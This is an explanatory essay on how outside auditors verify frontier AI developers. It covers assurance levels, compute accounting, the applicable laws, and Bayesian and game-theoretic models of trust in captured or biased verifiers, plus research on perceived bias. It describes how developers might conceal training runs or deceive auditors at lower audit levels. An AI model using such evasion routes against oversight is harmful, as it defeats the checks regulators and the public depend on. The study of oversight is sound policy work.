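# Trust in Third-Party Verifiers of AI Developers, and What Happens When a Party Judges Them Biased

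## What does a third-party verifier do, and who has to believe it?

A third-party verifier checks whether another party's claim is true, or whether that party is keeping a commitment, and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves. Auditors do this for company accounts, test laboratories for electrical goods, and international inspectors for nuclear material. The work is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where it mainly concerns developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

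Every such arrangement has three roles. The verifier checks the conduct of the inspected party, which is a company or state. The relying party acts on the verifier's report and bears the loss if the report is wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that more openness by the inspected party would be of limited help, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and most outsiders would need an expert to interpret them anyway. Outsiders therefore need a verifier to look on their behalf, and they have to take its word for what it finds.

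### Audits, compute reporting and inspections

An auditor systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and activities and compares them with the organisation's own claims or an outside standard. An AI developer's claims concern safety and security. It may claim, for instance, that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or that it followed its own published policy when it decided to release the model. The auditor may see the model with its safeguards switched off, read internal risk assessments and interview staff. Regulators, customers, investors and insurers then act on a report that contains much less than the auditor saw. For example, under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, the auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor review them on its premises and may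 restrict note-taking. The developer then sends the state's attorney general a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

Compute reporting means declaring to an outside body how much computing power a party holds or uses to train AI models. Computing power roughly tracks capability, and several laws use it to decide whom they cover. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and the comparable European Union figure is 10²⁵, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A verifier tests either the declared amount or the company's claim that it has run no large training job it failed to declare. The evidence includes records of how the company allocated its processors, training logs and, in the more demanding versions, cryptographic records that would expose later tampering.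 Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting, warn that it is technically hard, and expect that auditors will have to take the company's figures on trust in lighter audits. Regulators use the result to decide whether a law applies, and other developers and governments act on it when they have agreed to the same ceiling.

In an inspection, inspectors visit a site to check the claim that its chips match the declaration in number, type and use. They examine the hardware, talk to staff and may take samples. If they arrive at short notice, the host has less time to hide anything. The party relying on the result is usually a state, since the practice comes largely from arms control. For AI, inspection is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections, and destructive testing of sample hardware to find tampering, for the most demanding kind of audit they describe.

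### Three kinds of reliance

Most existing arrangements check a company on behalf of the public, or of a regulator acting for it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. A regulator that distrusts a report often has other options. For example, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request technical documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

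A company relying on a report about a rival is worse placed, because it has no general right to see the rival's internal records. A developer that holds back a model for further testing falls behind one that does not, so it has reason to hold back only if it thinks the others are doing the same. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that if only some companies take part in auditing, the responsible ones bear the burden while the least safe ones still endanger the public. A company that disbelieves the auditor's report on a rival can do little except stop holding back its own models.

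The stakes are higher between states, and no regulator has authority over them. Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility that auditors might one day verify cooperation between the United States and China on baseline standards of AI safety and security. Each government could check the auditors' report against its own intelligence, but neither could compel the other to open a data centre. A government that made a mistake might lose a military advantage it could not regain.

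Suppose that two developers, A and B, agree that neither will train a model above a certain size until both have improved their security. An auditor goes through B's computing records, finds no such training run, and reports this. The report is correct. But A knows that B provides most of the auditor's income, and A would lose its market if B were secretly ahead. A therefore starts its own run, B finds out and follows, and the agreement ends just as it would have ended with no auditor at all, although B had kept its word and the auditor had made no mistake. It would not have helped if regulators, journalists and B's customers had all believed the report, because the decision lay with A. (Had the report been false and A believed it, the agreement would have lasted longer, at A's expense. Belief keeps cooperation going, but only accuracy makes it worth having.)

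### Independence, conflict of interest and capture

A had no reason to think the auditor was independent. A verifier is independent in fact if it is free of improper influence, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe it is. The auditor in the example was independent in fact but not in appearance. A verifier whose accounts show nothing improper but which has a secret understanding with the company would appear independent without being so.

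A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a verifier's judgment, whether or not it ever changes a finding. Money is the most obvious such tie, but a friendship, a strong conviction or a career that leads back to the company can also be one. Capture is worse, because the verifier's reports then serve one party regardless of the facts. A clean report from a captured verifier is not evidence, since the verifier would have issued it anyway, but one from a verifier that only has a conflict of interest may still be good evidence. People call both kinds of verifier "biased", so they can easily mistake evidence of a tie for proof that every report is unreliable.

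Legislators have had to decide which ties disqualify an auditor. Illinois forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. A California law of September 2026 goes further. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, it excludes auditors with any financial, business, employment or other interest that one would reasonably expect to impair their objectivity. This comes close to a test of appearance, because it depends on what an observer would expect and requires no proof that the auditor distorted a finding. The British government's AI Security Institute shared this concern when it wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside evaluation supports public confidence by removing "real or perceived conflicts or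 biases".

### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues have given the most detailed account of what verification of AI developers could become. Under their definition of frontier AI auditing, an outside body verifies a frontier developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. It must do both rigorously, with deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means a general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. The audit covers the whole company because a true finding about one model can still mislead. For example, the flagship product may be well controlled while a riskier version runs inside the company with fewer safeguards.

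Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that already evaluate AI developers, including the non-profits METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Transluce. Miles Brundage's own institute, AVERI, favours compulsory audits for all frontier developers. By the definition above, this is a conflict of interest, though an open one. It gives more reason to doubt their case for auditing than their account of what different audits can detect.

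That account takes the form of four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The costs are loose estimates, which they give with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor still assumes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | That the company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
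| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, compute records, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, departures from policy in the areas examined | That those areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undeclared training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
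| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Each higher level lets the audit withstand more dishonesty from the company. An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company says and looks for obvious contradictions. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, reproducing some of the company's own tests and checking that the model under examination is the one customers use, but still presumes good faith. AAL-3 drops most of that presumption, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party, one that expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat, would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very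 high. AAL-4 is meant for that party and provides what they call "treaty-grade" assurance. AAL-2 may be enough for a regulator with its own powers of investigation, but probably not for a rival with its market at risk or a state with its security at risk.

The AAL scale measures doubt about the company much more than doubt about the auditor. Up to AAL-3, the relying party must still believe that somebody on the audit side is honest. AAL-4 reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, by spreading the risk across several teams with no shared dependencies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 within months, given some investment. They expected AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at best.

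Current practice reaches AAL-1 at most, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report was among the first examples. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only query a model as ordinary users do. They worked under confidential contracts that varied from case to case, and did one-off assessments of systems that the companies kept changing. They seldom looked at how a company governed itself. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

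Established industries do better on nearly all of this. Financial auditors routinely read highly sensitive records, work to common standards and, when they audit US public companies, answer to an oversight board. Aviation also requires designs to be approved in advance and incidents to be reported. Brundage and colleagues do not treat either industry as a gold standard, citing the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they link to too much self-certification by Boeing.

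Part of the gap is scientific. The AI Security Institute considered the science of evaluation too immature for anyone to certify that a system is safe. In September 2026, evaluators and companies told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that the science was still far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Even a completely trusted evaluator could report only what it found under test conditions.

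### Who evaluates AI developers now, and what the law requires

Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR he estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many are non-profits, such as METR and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Consultancies have begun to enter the field. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems.

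As of early December 2026, no American or European law requires AI developers to hire an outside evaluator, but an Illinois law will from 1 January 2028. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model above the 10²⁶ threshold will have to retain an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the Act's safety framework and transparency rules. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Mondaq. California's new laws regulate who may carry out audits but don't require developers to have one.

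The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. Companies can show compliance with the Act by signing the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and signatories to its safety chapter commit to independent external evaluations. They may claim an exemption if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, made on 29 August 2026, covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

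The only federal commitment so far is a voluntary accord that the heads of six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Bills that would require independent evaluation are circulating in Congress, but lawmakers had reached no consensus on them by 4 December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). One House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers, which put the future of rules like Illinois's in question. On 19 November, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan released an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text has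 not yet been published.

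## How much doubt about the verifier can cooperation bear?

In the earlier example, developer A disregarded a correct report because B provided most of the auditor's income. A suspected that the auditor was captured, though it wasn't. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how strong such a suspicion can get before the agreement fails. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI auditors.

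### A clean report from a suspect auditor

Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is cheating. The auditor has a hit rate of 0.9, so it reports 90% of violations, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so it reports a violation in 10% of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such cases, B would be cheating in 200, and the auditor would miss 20 of them. B would be complying in the other 800, and the auditor would clear it in 720. So 20 of the 740 clean reports would be wrong, and if the auditor reports that B is clean, A should put the chance that B is cheating at 2.7%.

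That calculation takes the auditor's honesty for granted. Let *b* be the probability, in A's view, that the auditor is captured and always reports "clean". A cheating B then gets a clean report with probability *b* + 0.1(1 − *b*), and a complying B gets one with probability *b* + 0.9(1 − *b*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(cheating, given a clean report) = 0.2[*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)] / {0.2[*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)] + 0.8[*b* + 0.9(1 − *b*)]}

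This simplifies to (0.02 + 0.18*b*) / (0.74 + 0.26*b*). The result is 2.7% when *b* is 0, 12.6% when *b* is 0.5, and 20%, A's starting estimate, when *b* is 1. If A will tolerate at most a 10% chance that B is cheating, it leaves once *b* exceeds about 0.35. A can therefore believe that the auditor is probably honest and still be right to leave. The arithmetic is the same whether A's suspicion rests on evidence or on a psychological tendency to see bias in anyone who clears a rival.

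Making the auditor more skilful does little to help. Even if an honest auditor never missed a violation, the limit on *b* would rise only from 0.35 to 0.42. Sending the same auditor back does even less. With *b* at 0.5, a second clean report lowers A's estimate from 12.6% to 12.2%, but by the fifth it has risen to 13.6%, because an honest auditor would quite often have raised a false alarm by then and a captured one never would. (A second auditor would help more, as long as B could not have captured both.)

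A's opinion of B matters a great deal. The table keeps the 10% tolerance and the same auditor, and varies only A's initial estimate.

| A's initial estimate that B is cheating | Estimate after a clean report from a fully trusted auditor | Highest *b* at which A still cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 1.5% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.35 |
| 30% | 4.5% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 6.9% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 10% | 0 |

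Parties on fairly good terms can tolerate a rather dubious verifier, but rivals who suspect each other need one they trust almost completely, and they are also the parties most likely to doubt it.

The 10% tolerance depends on the stakes. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005, revised 2006), a paper on trust between adversaries, derives the condition for cooperating from what each side could gain and lose. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 to A and mutual defection 0. A gets *e* if it cheats a cooperating B, and loses *a* if B cheats while A cooperates. Rearranged, Kydd's condition is that A should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that B will cheat is at most (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* + *a*). With *e* at 0.5 and *a* at 4.5, that is 10%. If A would lose eleven times as much from being cheated, the limit drops to 1%, and even a clean report from a perfectly honest auditor is not enough, because it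 leaves a 2.7% chance of cheating. This is one reason states may demand much more of a verifier than regulators do.

A verifier is sometimes captured completely. *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions* describes criminal networks that bribe or blackmail the monitors who are supposed to check hazardous waste shipments, so that the networks get their paperwork and can keep exporting the waste illegally.

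### The inspected party's fear of a false charge

B has the opposite worry, that the auditor will accuse it whatever it does. Let *c* be the probability B gives to that. If B complies, it faces an accusation with probability *c* + 0.1(1 − *c*), and if it cheats, with probability *c* + 0.9(1 − *c*). Cheating therefore raises the risk of an accusation by only (1 − *c*) × (0.9 − 0.1), and compliance pays only while:

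(1 − *c*) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

With a penalty of 10 and a gain of 5, the left side is 8(1 − *c*), which falls below 5 when *c* exceeds 0.375. Above that value, B does better by cheating, even if it would have kept its word under an auditor it trusted.

B may well refuse the agreement before that point. Even with an honest auditor, false alarms give a complying B an expected penalty of 1, and at *c* = 0.375 the expected penalty is about 4.4. If the agreement is worth 3 to B, it will not sign once *c* passes 0.22. Harsher penalties make B less willing to sign. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers that limit to about 0.06, although it raises the limit for compliance to 0.69.

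The inequality is a simple case of a general result about deterrence. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Topics in Repeated Games*, express the punishment for cheating as how much cheating changes the probability of each signal, multiplied by what follows from that signal. The notes also give an upper bound on the gain from cheating that an agreement can deter. The bound rises with the parties' patience, with how sharply cheating alters the signals, and with how much payoffs vary even when everyone complies. So if reports become less informative and the parties are no more patient than before, an agreement can make up the loss only by widening the gap between reward and punishment, and some of the punishment will fall on parties that did nothing wrong.

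### Why both sides need to accept the same report

So far A and B have each calculated separately, but a lasting agreement depends on what each expects of the other, because each complies today to keep the other's cooperation tomorrow. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again. They distinguish public monitoring, where all players see the same (possibly mistaken) signal of what each has done, from private monitoring, where each player sees only its own signal.

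Wolitzky shows the difference with a two-period game. In the first period, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. The second period stands for the rest of the relationship. The players get 3 each if both choose the "good" continuation, 1 each if both choose the "bad" one, and nothing if they choose differently. With an accurate public signal, they can agree to choose "good" if the signal shows that both cooperated and "bad" otherwise. A player who defects then gains 1 in the first period and loses 2 in the second, so both cooperate.

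Now suppose each player gets a private signal, with errors that are independent of the other's. If A is certain that B will cooperate and then gets a bad signal, A must attribute it to error. A also learns nothing about what B saw, so it has no reason to change its plans. But B can work this out, and if A will ignore bad signals, B may as well defect. Wolitzky proves that in any strict equilibrium (one in which each player would do worse by changing its plan) both players defect in the first period if there is any chance of error, however small. Theorists have found ways round this, but they involve players who randomise or who respond to information they know to be irrelevant, and Wolitzky notes that the realism of these solutions is debatable. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of the whole subject to the players' lack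 of common information.

Something similar can happen with a published report if the parties disagree about whether to trust its author. Suppose the auditor reports a violation by B, and A believes it and imposes the agreed penalty, perhaps by resuming a training run that it had suspended. B knows that it has complied, or is convinced that the auditor is hostile, so it thinks A has broken the agreement for no reason. B retaliates, and A takes this as a second violation. In Wolitzky's game, this is the outcome in which the players choose different continuations and both get nothing, whereas each gets 1 when both accept that punishment is due.

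These models are only a partial parallel, because their players see different signals, while A and B see the same report and disagree about whether to believe it. It is more dangerous for neither party to know how the other will react to a report than for A to know in advance that B will reject any adverse finding.

Cooperation can survive without perfect agreement if the players' signals are "almost public", meaning that each player can be nearly sure the other saw the same thing. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, show that players can always coordinate in such games if their behaviour depends only on a fixed number of the most recent signals. This is an argument for letting disputed findings under a verification agreement lapse after a while, so that a disagreement from years ago does not determine how each side responds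 today.

People also cope with private signals better than the theory predicts. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) had pairs of subjects play a prisoner's dilemma that had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Some saw each other's moves exactly. Others saw signals that were right 90% of the time, and each signal was visible either to both players or to only one. Subjects cooperated at similar rates in all three conditions, and under private monitoring they matched each other's moves only slightly less often. They managed this under noisy monitoring because the common cooperative strategies were lenient and did not punish a single bad signal.

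Players in a laboratory can be lenient because one betrayal costs them only a small sum. A developer that could lose its market to one secret training run can hardly risk waiting for a second bad report before it responds. Price-fixing cartels may be a better comparison, because their members can lose real money to secret price cuts. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research showing that cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to make sales figures common knowledge among their members, and that other cartels have used industry associations or joint sales agencies to collect and circulate information.

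### Why a biased adviser can be useful

A biased verifier can still be useful, depending on which way the bias runs and which report the verifier issues. The political scientist Randall Calvert made this point about political advice in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). Advice is worth having only if it might change a decision, and a neutral adviser's objection may be too weak to sway a leader who already leans towards a policy. An adviser known to favour the policy will seldom object, but an objection from that adviser is strong evidence that something is wrong. A rational leader may therefore prefer an adviser who shares the leader's leanings, even if neutral advice is just as easy to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a proposal.

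The auditing example has the same structure. Suppose A suspects that the auditor favours B, but the auditor reports a violation. A captured auditor would never do that, so this one is honest, and the chance that B is cheating is 69% whatever *b* was. Likewise, if A suspects that the auditor is hostile to B but the auditor clears B, the chance of cheating is 2.7%, the same as if A had trusted the auditor completely.

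Which bias is tolerable therefore depends on what A would do without a report. In the main example, A begins with a 20% estimate and a 10% limit, so it won't cooperate unless a convincing clean report changes its mind. An auditor known for being hard on B suits A well but is bad for B, which would be accused 37% of the time when complying if *c* is 0.3. If A started from an estimate of 5%, it would cooperate by default and would mainly need a believable warning, which an auditor friendly to B could provide.

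A has to know the direction of the bias. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that the auditor always clears B and a 30% chance that it always accuses B, a clean report leaves an 11.4% chance that B is cheating, which is over A's limit. If A suspected only a bias toward clearing B, the figure would be 9%.

It is less clear that people reason this way. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) ran an experiment with two sources that told the truth when they knew it and otherwise reported the answer they favoured. A report against a source's bias therefore had to be true. Participants often failed to act on such reports, and gave too much weight to reports that matched the source's bias. If governments and companies do the same, they will fail to use some of the best evidence a biased verifier can give them.

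Calvert's advisers don't act strategically; they make recommendations with fixed probabilities, and the leader knows their bias. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, let the adviser choose what to say based on its likely effect. A policy maker who leans towards a project still does best with an adviser who leans the same way, but ignores one who is too strongly opposed, since that adviser would object to almost anything. They then add a parliament that must approve the project. If parliament is sceptical enough, the policy maker has reason to pick an adviser closer to parliament's view, accepting somewhat less useful advice because it is more likely to persuade parliament. A government that had to convince its own legislature that a rival state was complying would be in much the same position, and might want a verifier more suspicious than it would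 choose for itself.

### Kydd's biased mediator

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that in some disputes only a biased mediator will be believed. One side, the holder, is content with the status quo. The holder doesn't know whether the other side, the challenger, is willing to fight to change it, and can offer a concession to avert a war. A mediator with some information about the challenger's resolve reports to the holder, who then makes an offer. The challenger either accepts the offer or fights.

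If the holder believes that the challenger will fight, it offers more, and a bigger offer makes war less likely. So a mediator who only wants peace will always warn that the challenger is ready to fight, even when the mediator has information suggesting otherwise. The holder understands this and ignores the warning. A mediator who shares some of the holder's interest in the outcome dislikes unnecessary concessions and would tell the holder if the challenger seemed likely to back down, so the holder can believe that mediator when it advises a concession.

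In Kydd's illustrative example, the holder has 60% of whatever is in dispute, would win a war 40% of the time, and hears from a mediator whose information is right 60% of the time. When this information suggests that the challenger will back down, telling the truth leads to a 20% chance of war and lying cuts it to about 3%, so the mediator is strongly tempted to lie. The mediator will be honest only if it cares about the holder's share at least 0.78 times as much as the holder does. If it cares more than about 1.38 times as much, it would hide a real danger to prevent a concession.

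Kydd's main cases are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and they did not believe him. In 1999 Moscow was telling Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. The Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes this to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia. Kosovo is weaker evidence than the Falklands, since NATO had been bombing for months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

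### Vouching for a partner

Kydd's later paper, *The Honest Broker*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a different task. Each of two parties would like to cooperate but fears the other will exploit it, and the mediator must tell each whether the other can be trusted. In a single encounter, the mediator will be honest with both only if it is what Kydd calls exploitation averse, meaning it would rather see no cooperation than see either side exploit the other.

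A mediator biased towards A fails this test. It can be honest with A about B, because it does not want B to exploit A. But it would be happy for A to exploit B, so it will vouch for A whatever it knows about A, and B will not believe it. A mediator that cares only about achieving cooperation also fails, because it will vouch for everybody.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The "unbiased" mediator in the 2003 paper is indifferent to the terms of a settlement, and such a mediator is not credible in either paper. An exploitation-averse mediator wants a moderate outcome, so it shares each side's wish to keep the other from taking everything.

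In a second version of the model, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then defects. The prospect of future work can keep a moderately biased mediator honest, but not one that gains too much if its favourite wins. Kydd's example of a mediator with little to lose is President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain enormously from success and was unlikely to get another such opportunity.

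### What carries over to verifiers

A verifier reports whether a party is keeping its word, which is much closer to vouching than to judging resolve. Kydd's 2003 claim that a go-between *must* be biased applies where one side is deciding how much to concede, so it does not carry over to verifiers. Under a mutual agreement, both sides usually have to believe the verifier, and bias towards either one prevents that.

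The failure of the pure peacemaker does carry over, and is easy to overlook because such a body looks neutral. An inspectorate whose staff would lose their jobs if the agreement collapsed, or whose leaders believe that any agreement is better than none, has a reason to report compliance whatever it finds. A relying party should therefore raise its estimate of *b*, even if the inspectorate has no tie to the inspected party. The relying party needs a verifier that would rather let the agreement fail than let one side cheat under it.

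Kydd also points out that a mediator cannot help by passing on what the parties say about themselves, since a party that would bluff to its opponent will also bluff to the mediator. An AAL-1 audit has the same problem because it relies mostly on the company's own statements. A rival has little reason to believe those statements more after an auditor repeats them.

However, people with independent knowledge of a party often have ties to it. Haig was well placed to judge whether Britain would fight because of his long association with British officials, and Kydd thinks that the same association probably contributed to his bias. Park and Squintani (2024) analyse the resulting choice between an adviser with closely aligned views but imprecise information and a more biased one who knows more. In the auditing example, a clean report leaves a 10% chance that the other side is cheating, whether it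 comes from a fully trusted auditor that catches only 60% of violations or from one that catches 90% but has a 35% chance of being captured. A should be indifferent between the two, and if it thinks capture is any more likely than 35%, it should choose the less able auditor.

Verifiers have one advantage over Kydd's mediators, who offer only "cheap talk", statements that require no sacrifice to make and come with no proof. An auditor can show its methods and some of its evidence, and the more of this A can check for itself, the less the auditor's motives matter.

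Reputation is probably a weaker safeguard for verifiers than for mediators. In Kydd's repeated game, everyone sees when a party defects, so a mediator who vouched for that party loses credibility. A secret training run might never be discovered, and the auditor who missed or concealed it would keep being hired. The game also penalizes only false reassurance, so a mediator can always protect itself by issuing a warning. An auditor with the same incentive would have reason to accuse B when in doubt, which would please A but bring B closer to the point where complying is no longer in its interest.

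## Why do parties conclude that a verifier is biased, and when are they right?

A and B may come to suspect the auditor partly because of what it reports. Suppose B has kept its word, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditor is hostile and would accuse it whatever it did. The auditor then reports a violation. An honest auditor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 would wrongly accuse a complying company only 10% of the time, so by Bayes' rule B should raise its estimate that the auditor is hostile from 10% to 53%. If B had cheated, it would have expected an honest auditor to catch it, and its estimate would rise only to 11%. An innocent company that is accused therefore has far more reason than a guilty one to conclude that the auditor is hostile, even when the auditor has made an honest mistake.

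A is in a similar position when the auditor clears B. Say A initially sees a 10% chance that the auditor is captured. A clean report should raise this to 13% if A had put the chance that B was cheating at 20%, but to 30% if A had put it at 80%. So two governments could start with the same opinion of an auditor, read the same report and reasonably end up trusting the auditor to different degrees. Suspecting a source that contradicts you isn't irrational, but the inference is only as reliable as your original view of the facts. Psychologists have found that people trust their own views too much and also misperceive the reports.

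### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Sixty-eight were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 were neutral or mixed in their views. All the students rated the coverage on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant fair and higher numbers meant bias in favour of Israel. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each side thought the coverage favoured the other.

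Part of the disagreement was about what fair coverage would look like. Someone who believes the truth lies almost wholly on one side will think a balanced account is slanted. But the two groups also remembered the coverage differently. Pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. At least one group must have misperceived the coverage. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what each group remembered, the groups still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair.

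Within both partisan groups, the students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. The correlations were moderate (0.31 for the pro-Israeli group and 0.41 for the much smaller pro-Arab group), but they give little reason to expect a government's or company's own experts to judge an auditor more calmly than its generalists would.

Scores of later experiments and surveys have found the same effect in other places and on other subjects, but it does not always appear. When Vallone and colleagues surveyed 160 voters by telephone just before the 1980 presidential election, two thirds said the media had been fair, although 89% of those who saw a bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants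 had strong feelings about either candidate. Rival developers with a market at stake, or states protecting their security, have much more reason to care. Vallone and colleagues expected referees and labour arbitrators to face similar accusations, but tested only news coverage.

The Beirut study suggests that complaints from both sides are poor evidence of a verifier's neutrality, though people sometimes cite them in its defense. Committed partisans on both sides may complain about a report that is fair, or about one that leans moderately either way.

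### The bias blind spot

Most people think their own judgment is less distorted than the judgment of people who disagree with them. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, trace this "bias blind spot" to two habits of thought. One is naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. If someone has the information and still disagrees, bias seems the obvious explanation. The other is the introspection illusion. People check themselves for bias by looking for a biased motive, and usually find none because most biases work unconsciously. They judge other people by their behaviour and circumstances, and give little weight to those people's assurances that they are unbiased.

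In one experiment, pairs of participants took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The researchers then told one of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, regardless of their actual performance. The supposed high scorers considered the test reasonably valid, while the supposed low scorers tended to dismiss it. Even after reading a description of self-serving bias, participants were more likely to think it had affected their partner's opinion of the test than their own.

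In another study, Stanford students read an anonymous fellow student's opinions on ten political issues and rated how much good reasons and biases had shaped them. The more students disagreed with the opinions, the less they attributed them to good reasons (a correlation of −0.58). They also attributed them more to bias, but this relationship was much weaker (0.18). If parties treat verifiers in the same way, a verifier that issues an unwelcome report may lose its reputation for sound reasoning well before anyone accuses it of favouritism.

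People also tend to expect neutral third parties to agree with them. A and B could therefore find it easy to appoint an auditor, since each expects to be vindicated, but at least one of them is likely to be disappointed. They may also disagree about what counts as a qualification. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross report that varsity and intramural athletes, white and minority students, and Arabs and Jews all thought that belonging to their own group gave people more insight and less bias than belonging to the other group. Similarly, an evaluator who used to work for an AI developer might seem well informed to that developer and compromised to its rivals.

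The blind spot affects verifiers too. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) cites research in which physicians recognised that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but thought they themselves resisted the influence. An auditor who sincerely denies that fees affect its findings may be just as wrong. But outsiders can exaggerate how much money influences people. College students' plans to donate blood did not depend on whether they would be paid, yet they assumed that payment would sway their peers. A may therefore overestimate how much B's fees influence the auditor, while the auditor underestimates it.

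### The conflict spiral

*When disagreement gets ugly* (Kennedy and Pronin, 2008) describes a spiral in which disagreement leads people to see each other as biased and so to act more aggressively, which makes them look more biased.

Kennedy and Pronin tested the links separately. Princeton University's *Taking a deeper look at how people relate to each other* (2009) describes two of the studies, in which students read either a mock interview with a college president about affirmative action or two fictitious students' opinions of a proposed grading policy. The more they disagreed with a speaker, the more biased they thought the speaker was. In other studies, the researchers prompted some participants to think of an adversary as biased, and those participants responded with more hostility. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers created the perception themselves.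 Finally, others saw people who responded with hostility as more biased and less deserving of cooperative gestures.

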